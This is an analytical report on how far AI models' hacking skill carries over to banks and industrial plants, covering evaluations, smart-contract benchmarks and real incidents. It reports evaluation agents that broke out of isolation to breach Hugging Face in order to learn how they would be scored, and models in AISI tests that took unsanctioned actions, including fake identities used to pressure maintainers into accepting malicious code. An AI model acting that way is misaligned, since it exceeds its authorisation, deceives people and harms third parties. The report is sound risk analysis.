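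OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes a bolder claim than Irregular does. It says that Astra, working on its own, can discover new flaws in many "well-protected" systems and turn them into working attacks, which puts Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. The two companies' claims may be compatible. OpenAI's "well-protected" could describe a fully updated commercial product, and Irregular's "fully hardened" could describe one with every available protection turned on, but neither company defines its term precisely enough to be sure.

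Sceptics suspect developers of exaggerating because a dangerous model sounds impressive, which is a reason to be cautious about any single company's account of its own model. But the Critical rating also burdened OpenAI, which tightened its safeguards, and Irregular and AISI have both measured large gains in their own tests. Developers' claims about well-defended systems are harder to confirm because there is little outside evidence.

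### Intrusions into live systems

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that an AI system had done 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets. People stepped in at only four to six decision points, according to the summary in *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a state-sponsored group and said only a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The targets it listed included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

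The range of sectors attacked somewhat supports direct transfer, since the attackers evidently thought one system could work against very different organisations. But a chemical manufacturer has an ordinary office network, and spies who want documents don't need to go beyond it. Anthropic did not describe attacks on a bank's ledger or a plant's controls. It also did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot judge how well they were defended.

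*BlueSTAR* goes further and concludes that a complete intrusion at machine speed no longer requires a skilled attacker. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, is better evidence for this than the espionage campaign, in which experienced operators chose the targets and made the main decisions. The intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI models undergoing a hacking evaluation, and they took thousands of actions in the company's live systems with nobody directing them. METR, which investigated the breach, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a shared board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation would score them.

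The breach of Hugging Face is strong evidence that AI hacking skill works on real systems as well as test ranges. The company also had some defences. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face's security staff had therefore noticed something, though not in time to keep the agents out. It is less clear how much the breach implies for other domains, because a company that runs modern software for programmers is much closer to what AI models handle best than a water utility is, and few attackers could run 700 agents at once.

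Other incidents came to light within weeks. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In August, OpenAI (2026) described a similar accident at Irregular. The testers had told OpenAI's models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and the fictional target of one exercise shared its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site through a basic flaw, then found login details there and used them. Irregular found no effect on anything beyond the site's own data. The accident shows that models can break into a poorly secured live site without special preparation, but it provides no evidence about well-secured sites.

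AISI also had an incident, during an evaluation that tested seven models on two ranges over 122 runs. In ten of the runs, two models took 19 actions that AISI had not authorised, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*. The two models tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented online identities to press its maintainers into accepting it. AISI had allowed internet access so that the models could fetch tools, and had switched off the developers' usual safeguards against hacking. It noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after the evaluation began, and contained it within about an hour.

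These actions included deceiving people as well as exploiting software, and an attacker must get past people to reach many well-defended systems. The reported attempts were clumsy, though. GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for two of the 19 actions, put a server with malicious code on the public internet, but the setup did not work. In September AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Such attacks reach a victim through software or services it trusts. AISI's finding comes from simulations, so it can indicate what the model will attempt but not whether live defences would stop it.

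Nobody can calculate a success rate from these cases, because incident reports seldom include the organisations that kept models out, and a company that repelled an AI agent may never learn that the attacker was an AI. The cases do show that the results on ranges are not just a product of artificial conditions, since models have got into live computers in several organisations, at least one of them through an elementary weakness. None of the published accounts describes a model taking control of a bank's core records, a power station or a weapons system.

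### From exercises to infrastructure harm

Some AI developers define their risk thresholds by harm to infrastructure but test models against them with capture-the-flag exercises. Reflection AI, an American company, did this for Beam, a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists two dangerous outcomes: a severe attack on critical infrastructure that causes deaths, catastrophic economic loss or significant disruption of critical services, and a general shift of advantage from defenders to attackers. Reflection would rate a model Critical if it contributed decisively to either outcome in a way that models already available could not. It rated Beam Limited, the level for models that make no material difference.

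Reflection based the rating largely on 50 exercises from Irregular. Forty test individual skills, and ten require long, multi-stage attacks. The model works alone in an isolated environment, may issue up to 1,000 commands, and passes only if it retrieves the hidden text. Beam solved 9 of the 14 exercises that Irregular rated easy, about half of the 21 rated medium, few of the 14 rated hard, and not the single one rated expert. It failed most of the long attacks. The strongest of the other models Reflection compared solved 31 of the 50 exercises.

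A high score on the exercises would have been a weak basis for predicting infrastructure harm. The exercises cover web applications, cryptography, network services and similar subjects, typically on Linux or Windows machines. A high score could support the premise that a model's hacking skill is general, but the exercises do not test the later premises of direct transfer, about access, damage and recovery. Reflection acknowledges part of this gap, calling success on the exercises "necessary but not sufficient evidence" of real offensive benefit because they contain no active defenders or hardened real-world targets.

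Even "necessary" may be too strong. Beam's score depended partly on the software that connected it to the test machines, which Reflection had not adapted for hacking. Reflection concedes that better software would probably raise the score, but argues that Beam fell too far short on the hard exercises for this to change its conclusion. That may be true of Beam as tested, but anyone can download the model and connect it to better software or train it further, so a test before release cannot establish the limit of what it will later be able to do. An attacker with a stolen password and modest help may also cause disruption without the skill to solve an expert exercise.

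Conclusions from low scores can also go out of date within months. Epoch AI lists several developers' results on Irregular's long attacks, the set from which Reflection took its ten scenarios. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, completed none. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of its attempts in April 2026. By September, Irregular measured a 59% success rate for Astra, which completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once.

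Reflection's threshold is also relative, because it depends on how much Beam adds to what other open models, or closed models with weak safeguards, already allow. This comparison makes sense for a company deciding whether to release one more model, since withholding Beam would achieve little if equally capable models were free to download. But it doesn't measure how dangerous those models are. If every developer compared its new model with the last one released, each could be rated Limited while the ability available to attackers kept rising. OpenAI avoids this problem by describing its Critical level in terms of what a model can do to well-protected software, which testers can examine directly. Showing that this ability could cause deaths or blackouts would still require evidence about the infrastructure itself.

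## Financial systems: shared software and simultaneous failure

Hacking ability carries over most directly to finance, because most money is a record in a computer. An intruder who controls the program that keeps a bank's ledger can move money by changing an entry, or freeze it by stopping the program. By contrast, an intruder who takes over a water company's computers still has to make the pumps do something harmful, and pumps have physical limits. Control of the software is therefore more likely to be enough to cause serious harm in finance than in most other domains. The main doubts are whether attackers can reach the ledger program and whether banks can undo the damage in time.

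### Theft, outage and systemic event

The largest losses so far have come from theft. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, reported that groups linked to North Korea stole billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025. According to SecurityBrief Asia, one cryptocurrency theft in CrowdStrike's figures was worth $1.46 billion, the largest financial heist ever reported. A loss of that size can ruin a firm and its customers, but banks elsewhere keep operating normally.

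An outage at one bank is a different kind of harm. Its customers can't pay or withdraw for a day, but its records still show who owns what, and shops can take cards from other banks.

In a systemic event, the financial system stops doing some job that the whole economy needs, such as settling payments. This can happen when many institutions fail together or when one irreplaceable institution fails. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors such risks in the European Union. According to its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), payment and clearing systems are particularly vulnerable because they have few substitutes. The amount stolen is a poor guide to whether an event is systemic. A clearing house that stopped for a day could damage the economy more than the $1.46 billion theft did, even if nothing was stolen.

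### From one flaw to a shortage of cash

The systemic path starts with shared software. The ESRB points out that financial institutions often run the same or very similar technology, so a flaw in a popular product could lead to a cluster of successful attacks. An attacker who compromised a supplier or an open-source library could reach every institution that used it. EU rules make most institutions keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the register may not cover the suppliers' own suppliers. In an International Monetary Fund (IMF) note, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) are likewise less concerned about new types of attack than about how far and fast AI could spread existing ones.

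Banks used to have some time to react. A researcher who finds a serious flaw often gives the software maker up to 90 days to repair it before publishing, and attackers then needed more time to write an exploit. The ESRB says the latest models can reportedly write one in well under a day, partly by studying the patch. Rushing a patch into a payment system risks causing an outage, but the bank stays exposed while it tests the patch.

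There are also more flaws to patch. *A Mythos moment?* (Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues, 2026) is a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. It counts newly published critical vulnerabilities, which averaged about seven a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25, and almost twenty a day in the weeks after 1 April 2026. The bulletin notes that the count also depends on how much software exists and how many people are searching it for flaws.

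If attackers exploited a shared flaw at several banks at once, those banks would stop sending payments that others were expecting. Suppose a bank has to pay out €10 billion over a day and expects to receive €9.8 billion, so it needs only €0.2 billion of its own. If outages at three other banks hold back €3 billion of the incoming money, it needs €3.2 billion, even though it hasn't lost any money.

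The bank can delay its own payments, which passes the shortage on to whoever was waiting for them. It can try to borrow, but lenders may refuse if they think it could fail next. It can also sell bonds, but if many banks sell the same bonds at once, the price falls and everyone else who holds them takes a loss. Depositors who can't tell whether a bank is insolvent or only short of cash for a day may withdraw their money, which makes the shortage worse. The ESRB adds that even temporary outages could have this effect if they were frequent or happened together, because people would come to see the system as fragile.

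The IMF's *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks* (2026) lists the same steps: payment disruptions, strained liquidity, fire sales and loss of confidence. The IMF says these "could follow" if an attack hits several institutions at once, but it gives no probability for any step.

### Three scenarios

The ESRB describes three hypothetical scenarios. In the mildest, criminals use AI against smaller banks, investment firms and cryptocurrency companies. One bank fails, some cryptocurrency companies go bankrupt, and customers move their deposits to larger banks, but the financial system keeps working. In another, foreign intelligence services hide inside the computer systems of large banks and central banks and copy confidential information for months without disrupting operations.

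Only the worst scenario is systemic. In it, a state obtains a powerful model, gains footholds in payment and clearing systems, and disrupts them all at once while a disinformation campaign frightens the public. The state then leaks the model so that criminals and activists join in.

The ESRB does not estimate how likely any of these scenarios is. The worst one would happen as described only if the attackers stayed hidden in several closely watched systems, European defenders lacked comparable AI models, the backup arrangements failed, and the disinformation worked. Even if each of these had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen. The disruption might still be severe if the disinformation failed, so the chance of severe disruption could be higher than that.

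The ESRB states its overall conclusion much more firmly than its scenarios. It says AI has caused a structural increase in systemic cyber risk, and that no framework can fully mitigate it yet. Much of its evidence about what attackers can do comes from reports about the new models and from AISI's results on "The Last Ones", a cyber range with no defenders. It acknowledges that data on real-world use are limited. Its data also end on 1 June 2026, before the breach of Hugging Face and the attacks on South Korean banks. However, the ESRB expects the models to eventually help defence more than attack.

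### The price of an attempt

An attacker targeting many institutions would have to pay for many attempts. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a full attack uses about 100 million tokens. At mid-2026 cloud prices, this would cost $5,000–$10,000 on Claude Mythos Preview, depending on the share of output tokens, which cost more than input tokens. Other leading models, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, would cost about a fifth as much. Cheaper models such as Grok or DeepSeek could cost as little as $50–$100.

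These prices are per attempt, whether or not it succeeds. AISI also allowed 100 million tokens for each attempt at "The Last Ones", and Mythos Preview finished three of its first ten. At that success rate, each success would cost about $17,000–$33,000 on average. Aldasoro and colleagues give no success rate for the cheap models, and a low price doesn't help an attacker if the model can't finish an attack of this length. The estimate also covers only tokens, not servers, stolen passwords, the attackers' time, or money laundering, and it doesn't account for defenders who interrupt the attack.

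Even so, the price of running a model is unlikely to protect a large bank from serious thieves for long. If a success on Mythos Preview cost a hundred times as much as this calculation suggests, it would still cost less than $4 million, a small fraction of the amount stolen in the largest thefts.

### Seven firms in South Korea

In late September and early October 2026, someone used AI tools to attack South Korean financial firms. The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026) reported that seven firms lost data on more than 67,000 people. Yegaram Savings Bank lost data on about 40,000 of them, and Shinhan Bank, one of the country's largest, lost data on about 25,000, according to The Straits Times' *South Korean banks on high alert after wave of cyberattacks*. KB Kookmin Bank and Hana Bank, also among the largest, lost data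 on fewer than 250 people between them. Two more banks blocked the attempts.

The stolen data included names, phone numbers, incomes, borrowing limits and national registration numbers. None of the published accounts mentions stolen money. The chairman of the Financial Services Commission, the national regulator, said there was no sign that the attacker had obtained data that could be used directly for payments, though criminals could use the leaked data for fraudulent calls and text messages.

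The attacker targeted peripheral systems in the banks' networks. At Shinhan, the attacker bypassed the login of a service that loan agents use to check applications. The attacker entered KB Kookmin through a mobile system for employees and Hana through a sales support system. KB Kookmin and Hana said their affected systems were separate from their internet and mobile banking, according to The Korea Times' *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026).

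CrowdStrike published its analysis on 7 October. According to The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026), the attacker used ARTEX, an open-source tool developed in China for testing defences. ARTEX is an agent that works with an outside language model to scan a target for weaknesses, plan a route in, and adjust the plan based on what it finds. The attacker mainly connected it to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, from one of the cheap model families in the BIS estimate. Two other models, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6, handled supplementary tasks through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

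The human attacker had a main server in Hong Kong and a second server that hosted ARTEX. The attacker or an accomplice asked an AI model where people sell stolen Korean data and which Telegram groups trade in it. The press accounts say these questions went to Claude, but CrowdStrike named models from other companies in the Claude Code sessions, so it's unclear which model answered.

No published account explains in detail which tasks a person did and which software did, unlike Anthropic's account of the 2025 espionage campaign. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, said human hackers would have needed weeks or months to attack so many firms. The speed suggests automation, but some of it may not have been AI. Investigators think the attacker probably also tried usernames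 and passwords from earlier leaks, which a simple program can do quickly.

The authorities found the same IP address, which identifies an internet connection, at all seven firms, so a single campaign is likely. Who ran it is much less certain. CrowdStrike has "moderate confidence" that the attacker speaks Chinese and wants money, but it names no known group. It bases this assessment on Chinese-language prompts and the use of ARTEX. The ARTEX clue is weak because anyone can download the tool.

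In one session, the attacker asked for a security researcher's résumé, giving an age of 26 and a university in Guangdong, China. But The Korea Times' *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026) reported that the attacker had first entered a birth date that would make the person 19. A man who answered the phone at a number in CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. By 8 October, police had identified 28 IP addresses, most of which hid the attacker's tracks.

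The case is real but limited evidence for direct transfer. An attacker with a cheap model and a free tool got into seven financial firms within days. The three largest victims had together spent about $92 million on information security the year before, so the attacks didn't work only on firms that had neglected their defences. But a website for loan agents is ordinary business software, and nobody has shown that the attacker reached a ledger or even tried to.

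The published accounts also don't mention a flaw that all seven firms shared. The campaign looks more like one attacker making many low-effort attempts and finding a different weak point at each firm than like the correlated failure that worries the IMF. Hwang Suk-jin, an expert quoted in The Korea Times, warned that the campaign could have been a trial run for larger attacks using the stolen information.

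### Programs that hold money

AI agents have come closest to moving money in experiments with smart contracts, which run on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that real attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave each agent an hour, the contract's code and balances, and a private copy of the blockchain, so no test ran on a live one. An agent succeeded if it increased its cryptocurrency holdings by at least a small minimum.

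In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench, a benchmark of 120 flaws reported in public auditing contests. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) objected in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* that most of the contests had ended before developers trained the newest models, so the models might have remembered the answers. They instead tested agents on 22 thefts that happened after the release of every model tested. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 541 real incidents and scores agents on 200 of them by how much of the original attacker's profit they can reproduce.

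| Test | Sample | Result | Simulated takings and model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCONE-bench, all contracts | 405 | Ten models together exploited 207 | $550.1 million |
| SCONE-bench, exploited after the models' training data ended | 34 | Three models together exploited 19 | Up to $4.6 million |
| New contracts with no known flaw (Xiao and colleagues) | 2,849 | Two new flaws | $3,694, for $3,476 in model costs |
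| EVMbench | A selected subset of 120 flaws | Best agent exploited 72% | – |
| Thefts after the models' release (Peng and colleagues) | 22 | No success in 110 attempts | $0 |
| CyberChainBench | 200 | Best agent made 44% of the original profit on average | $57.4 million, for about $480 |

The large sums came from contracts that the researchers chose knowing they were vulnerable, whereas a thief has to search for them. Two flaws account for 92% of the $4.6 million, and the agents started with a million units of cryptocurrency, far more capital than most thieves have. The search of new contracts is closer to what a thief would face. There, GPT-5 made an average profit of only $109 on each of its two exploits, because it had to pay for thousands of fruitless searches. But at least one of the two flaws was a real opportunity, since an attacker discovered it independently four days after the agents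 did and took about $1,000.

SCONE-bench gave agents more help than Peng and colleagues did, which may explain why Peng and colleagues' failed attempts seem to contradict its results. Xiao and colleagues supplied the code, the balances and a tool for finding the best way to trade stolen tokens. Peng and colleagues gave no hints and required agents to collect the blockchain's data, prepare the funds and finish with a net profit. Their best agent still detected 65% of the flaws. CyberChainBench gives the agent the type of flaw and the function that contains it, so its 44% result doesn't show that an agent could have found the flaw alone.

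The experiments by Peng and colleagues also ended in early March 2026. Mythos Preview later succeeded on all twelve of Cheng and colleagues' contracts, so the finding that earlier agents failed completely is probably out of date, even if those twelve were easier targets.

AI may also have played a part in a large theft. In November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error to take more than $120 million from Balancer, a service for trading cryptocurrency. According to *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the security company Halborn reported signs that the attacker had used a language model. Such signs don't show whether the model found the error or only helped with routine programming.

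### Why a bank is harder

Smart contracts are unusually well suited to attack by AI agents. The code and balances of many contracts are public, so an attacker can copy them and rehearse the theft until it works. The program that contains the flaw also holds the money, and no employee has to approve a payment. The owners often can't change the code after deploying it. They may also be anonymous, so a researcher who finds a flaw may have nobody to tell. Xiao and colleagues found no way to contact the developer of one of the two vulnerable contracts in their study.

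An attacker who wants to alter a bank's ledger first has to break into the bank's network, find the right machine and obtain the privileges to change it. The ledger program is usually private, so the attacker has no exact copy to practise on, and mistakes on the real one may alert the bank. The attacker then has to get the money out through payment systems that other people monitor.

Huang, Ji and colleagues split each of 387 vulnerable contracts across several addresses, leaving the code public, so that agents had to work out how the parts fitted together. The share of cases in which agents correctly identified the flaw fell from 23.5% to 6.6%, and agents often missed the flaw even when they found the right parts. A bank's internal systems are scattered across many more programs, most of them hidden from outsiders, so they would probably be harder still for agents to analyze.

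The protection banks get from closed software may not last. The IMF agrees that closed financial software is harder to attack than open-source software, but expects this advantage to erode quickly as models improve and leak. Xiao and colleagues expect agents to get better at reconstructing how a program works without its source code. Banks also run their private programs on top of open-source components and standard operating systems, which attackers can practise on as much as they like.

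### Why the damage might stay contained

Some of a bank's protections take effect only after an intruder gets in. When one bank pays another, both banks and the system that settles the payment keep their own records of it. Banks regularly compare such records, which is called reconciliation. If an intruder raised a balance at one bank, the change would have no matching entry elsewhere. To steal money this way, the intruder would have to alter several institutions' records or get the money out before anyone compared them. Reconciliation is less useful against an attack that shuts systems down, because banks can't read the records they need to compare.

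Banks can also reverse some payments. If a bank notices a forged transfer while the money is still in an account at another bank, it can ask that bank to freeze or return it. This no longer works once the thief has withdrawn cash or bought cryptocurrency, and instant payments leave less time to notice. Aldasoro and colleagues warn that disruptions to the payment and trading platforms that banks share can be hard to detect and undo. A central bank can lend to a sound bank that is short of cash because others have not paid it. This could keep the cash shortage from spreading through the financial system, if the central bank's own systems still work.

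Past incidents are somewhat reassuring. The ESRB says most cyber incidents in finance have been localised and haven't impaired the wider system. The closest thing to a test of simultaneous failure was an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed computers around the world, including some at banks. No financial crisis followed, even though the ESRB calls the outage the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates that it cost the 500 largest US companies more than $5 billion.

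An attack could be harder to recover from than that accident. CrowdStrike quickly found the fault and withdrew the update, the banks' records were intact, and nobody was trying to crash the computers again. An attacker might corrupt records as well as stop machines, and could save other flaws to exploit when the banks came back online. This is one reason supervisors want banks to prepare to recover from attacks as well as prevent them.

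Most attackers also have little to gain from a collapse. A thief needs a working payment system to move and spend the money, and the South Korean attacker was apparently looking for buyers. Bringing down payment systems makes more sense for a state in a conflict, like the attacker in the ESRB's worst scenario, or for a group that wants disorder for its own sake, so far fewer people are likely to try it than theft.

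The ESRB warns against relying too heavily on the historical record. It thinks the financial system has stayed stable because advanced attacks were expensive, rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped. The attacks in South Korea were cheap to run, succeeded at seven firms and overlapped within days, though there are no reports that they interrupted payments.

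## Critical infrastructure: from office networks to physical machinery

Attacking critical infrastructure usually takes more steps than attacking a bank's ledger. To do harm through the machinery, an attacker must reach the computers that control it and then make the machinery do something damaging. Sometimes an attacker can skip both steps, because the operator depends on its office systems and stops the plant when it loses them.

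### The layout of a plant

Staff at a water treatment works read email, send bills and plan repairs on an office network much like any other company's. A firewall, which blocks unapproved connections, separates this network from the plant's machines. Many operators also put a buffer zone between the two, where a server holds copies of production data so that office staff can read it without connecting to the machines.

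The control room is beyond the buffer zone. Operators there watch pressures, flows and chlorine levels on screens and can start a pump with a click. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) software collects these readings and passes on the commands. Engineers use other workstations to change the plant's control programs.

Those programs run on programmable logic controllers, rugged computers wired to the equipment. A controller might read the liquid level in a tank many times a second and switch a pump on or off to keep the level within set limits. It can keep doing this even if it loses contact with the control room.

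Dangerous processes usually have a separate safety system, with its own sensors, controllers and shut-off valves. If the pressure passes a fixed limit, the safety system stops the process, whatever the ordinary controller commands. Some protections contain no software, such as a relief valve that a spring holds shut until the pressure overcomes it.

Real sites often have connections that are missing from the network plan. Contractors install mobile modems to service controllers remotely, sometimes without documenting them properly. TechRadar's *We need to stop confusing compliance with security* cites research by the security company Forescout, which found that seven in ten exposed controllers of one Rockwell model used mobile networks. An attacker who finds such a modem may reach the controller without passing through the office network or the control room.

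### Two routes to a stoppage

The Ukrainian power cuts of 2015 and 2016 are the best-known examples of attackers manipulating the physical process. On 23 December 2015, intruders cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers of three regional power companies. They had entered the companies' office networks months earlier through deceptive emails and collected the passwords that employees used to connect to the control systems. They then used the operators' own control software to open circuit breakers at dozens of substations. They also wiped computers and disabled the devices that relayed commands to some substations, so operators could not close the breakers there from the control room. Engineers drove out and closed them by hand, and power was back within about six hours.

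A year later, intruders attacked a single transmission substation and blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time malware, later named Industroyer, used grid equipment's own protocols to send commands to the breakers. But its component for disabling the relays that protect equipment from dangerous currents failed. The second attack was more automated than the first and did less harm. In both cases, engineers who could operate the breakers by hand kept the outage short.

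The other route goes through business systems. In May 2021, criminals locked computers on the office network of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. They got in with a leaked password to an old remote-access account that required no second proof of identity. Investigators found no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls. Colonial shut the pipeline down itself, fearing that the attack would spread, and paid a ransom of about $4.4 million. By the time it restarted the pipeline five days later, panic buying had emptied many petrol stations in the Southeast.

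Colonial's attackers needed no knowledge of pumps or pipelines, and the freight company's intruder could similarly stop deliveries through the dispatch database. An AI model that can take over an ordinary company network therefore already has most of the skill needed to disrupt infrastructure this way.

A stoppage of this kind is also limited, because the machinery is undamaged and the operator can restart it after confirming that the controls are safe. An attacker who destroyed a large transformer could cause a much longer outage, because a replacement can take a year or more to arrive.

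### What machinery demands of an attacker

OT equipment uses its own protocols, but these are a fairly small obstacle because many don't check who is sending a command. Since at least March 2026, a group that US agencies believe to be affiliated with Iran has attacked controllers in American water systems, energy companies and government facilities. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that the group installed the manufacturers' own configuration software and connected to controllers that were open to the internet, so it needed no exploit.

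Knowing which command will do harm is harder. The security company Kaspersky reviewed roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations for the second quarter of 2026, and only a handful reached the machinery. In one of these, an intruder at an Israeli food producer changed refrigeration valve settings so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The intruder apparently knew how the refrigerant would flow and that it would wreck the compressors.

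Help Net Security contrasts this attack with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water and desalination plants. ZionSiphon deleted itself because of an error in the code that checked whether it had reached the right target, and its developer had barely begun the function meant to raise chlorine levels and pressure. The article goes too far in attributing the whole difference between the two outcomes to knowledge of the machinery. The faulty check was an ordinary programming error, of a kind language models are good at finding. AI could have fixed it without any knowledge of water treatment, but the malware would then have reached a sabotage function that did almost nothing.

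Some equipment also takes very little knowledge to misuse. On the night of 11–12 October 2026, attackers raised the temperature of refrigerators and freezers at about 700 shops and other businesses in France. Some went from −27°C to more than 50°C, according to the Greek newspaper Proto Thema's *Οι χάκερ του Ιράν χτυπούν πλέον πραγματικές υποδομές*. Large amounts of food spoiled, and Le Monde counted at least 15 fires linked to the attack. France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Far more people know that heating a freezer will spoil its contents than know how to rupture a refinery pipe.

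An attacker who understands a process in general still doesn't know which valve a particular controller moves. Engineers write the control program for each site, and the names in it may mean nothing to an outsider. The project files that hold these programs are therefore valuable to attackers. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises research on one Iran-linked group by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In 2023 the group put slogans on operators' screens. It has since copied project files, rewritten control programs and falsified the readings shown to operators. Unit 42 says the group spent 18 months building the computers and software for this work.

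AI agents rely on trial and error, which is much harder with machinery. In a live plant, one wrong command may stop a pump and alert the staff, and the agent may have to wait minutes or hours to see whether a change worked. A replica plant would solve this problem, but it is expensive. Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges and came to light in 2010, was reportedly tested on real centrifuges. It is widely attributed to the United States and Israel.

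An attacker who wants to cause an explosion or a toxic release usually has to defeat the safety system as well. In 2017, intruders got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, but their tampering made the safety system shut the plant down, which exposed them. The Iranian-affiliated group attacking American controllers has disabled shutdown and alarm logic, according to The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026). This is a worrying sign of intent, but it would be less serious if the logic ran on ordinary controllers and a separate safety system was still working. The article does not specify whether this was the case.

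### Which hacking skills carry over

Thapa and colleagues, from the Australian research agency CSIRO, say attackers can use leading models to speed up reconnaissance, deceive people, adapt exploits and coordinate multi-stage attacks, though a plant's operating constraints also affect the risk. All four are ordinary hacking skills that would help an attacker reach a plant's controls, but they don't include knowing what to do with the valves.

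An attacker might get around this by exploiting what the operator's staff know. In a hypothetical example from Thapa and colleagues, an electricity grid's staff use an AI assistant that consults manuals and incident records. An attacker tampers with one of those sources, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but looks routine. A tired employee under time pressure accepts it. The attacker doesn't have to send a command to a breaker, but must still know enough about the grid to plant advice that is harmful and believable.

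Before the current generation of models, researchers expected AI to help mainly the experts. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, a study from CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, predicted that advanced attackers would fail less often if they used machine learning to model the industrial process, but that less sophisticated attackers would not see this benefit. The study also warned that a model trained on data from the plant's own network could generate fake sensor readings that would cause the control system to make damaging adjustments. An attacker would need the plant's data first, so this technique suits someone who has already been inside the network for some time. Language models could instead help beginners, by giving them the basic knowledge of operational technology (OT) that experts already have.

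### The "Cooling Tower" range

AISI's operational technology (OT) range, "Cooling Tower", contains a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and parts of the attack take place on ordinary IT systems. Mythos Preview could not complete the attack in April 2026.

The AI Security Institute warned against taking that failure as evidence that the model was bad at OT, because the model had got stuck on the IT sections. The April result therefore left its OT skill almost entirely unmeasured.

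A month later AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts. This result does give a rough measure of OT skill. The model completed the OT sections in at least 30% of the attempts that got past the IT sections, since at most ten got that far. If only five did, the figure would be 60%. Ten attempts are again too few for a precise estimate.

The April result, which might have reassured operators, was out of date in about a month. The newer version was a later stage of the same model, and AISI points out that large jumps do not always require a new release.

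If all the steps within each range were equally hard and independent, the newer version would have succeeded at about 84% of the steps on "Cooling Tower" and 98% on "The Last Ones". The industrial range's steps may be harder, or AISI may have divided that attack into larger steps. The completion rates, 3 in 10 and 6 in 10, are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

Like "The Last Ones", "Cooling Tower" had no defenders. In a real plant, a command from an unfamiliar computer might stand out, because the same few machines exchange much the same messages every day. But many small operators have nobody watching for such commands.

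The success shows that a leading model can complete an attack that moves from ordinary computers into industrial ones when nobody interferes. But the attack was simulated, and physical damage depends on equipment that the simulation may represent only crudely. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model could have worked out how to wreck a particular refinery or kept a real safety system from stopping the process.

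There is little other test evidence. The security company Alias Robotics entered an AI agent in a 2025 hacking contest on industrial systems, and its *Case Studies* presents this as proof that the agent can adapt to realistic operational technology problems. But the company is describing its own product, and contest puzzles lack most of a working plant's protections.

### AI in a water utility's network

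The best-documented attempt by an AI-assisted attacker to reach operational technology (OT) targeted the water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico. The utility was one of several Mexican government organisations that an unknown attacker broke into between December 2025 and February 2026. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the stolen data. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial security, to study the intrusion at the utility.

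According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, the attacker got into the utility's office network in January and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server with software that connects the plant's systems to the office network and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. Although nobody had told it anything about industrial systems, Claude identified the server as a possible way into the plant and rated it a valuable target.

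The web page asked for a single password. Claude read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of default passwords and guesses based on what it knew about the victim, and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker had breached the OT. Dragos based this conclusion on more than 350 items, mostly scripts the AI had written for the attacker, so it could have missed a later attempt that left no trace in them.

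The attack reached the login page of a system next to the plant's controls and stopped there because the password guesses failed. Help Net Security credits the utility's password practices, although Dragos does not say why the guesses failed. Claude had identified the right system to target, but nobody can tell from this case whether it understood the equipment behind the login or what would have happened if the attacker had got in.

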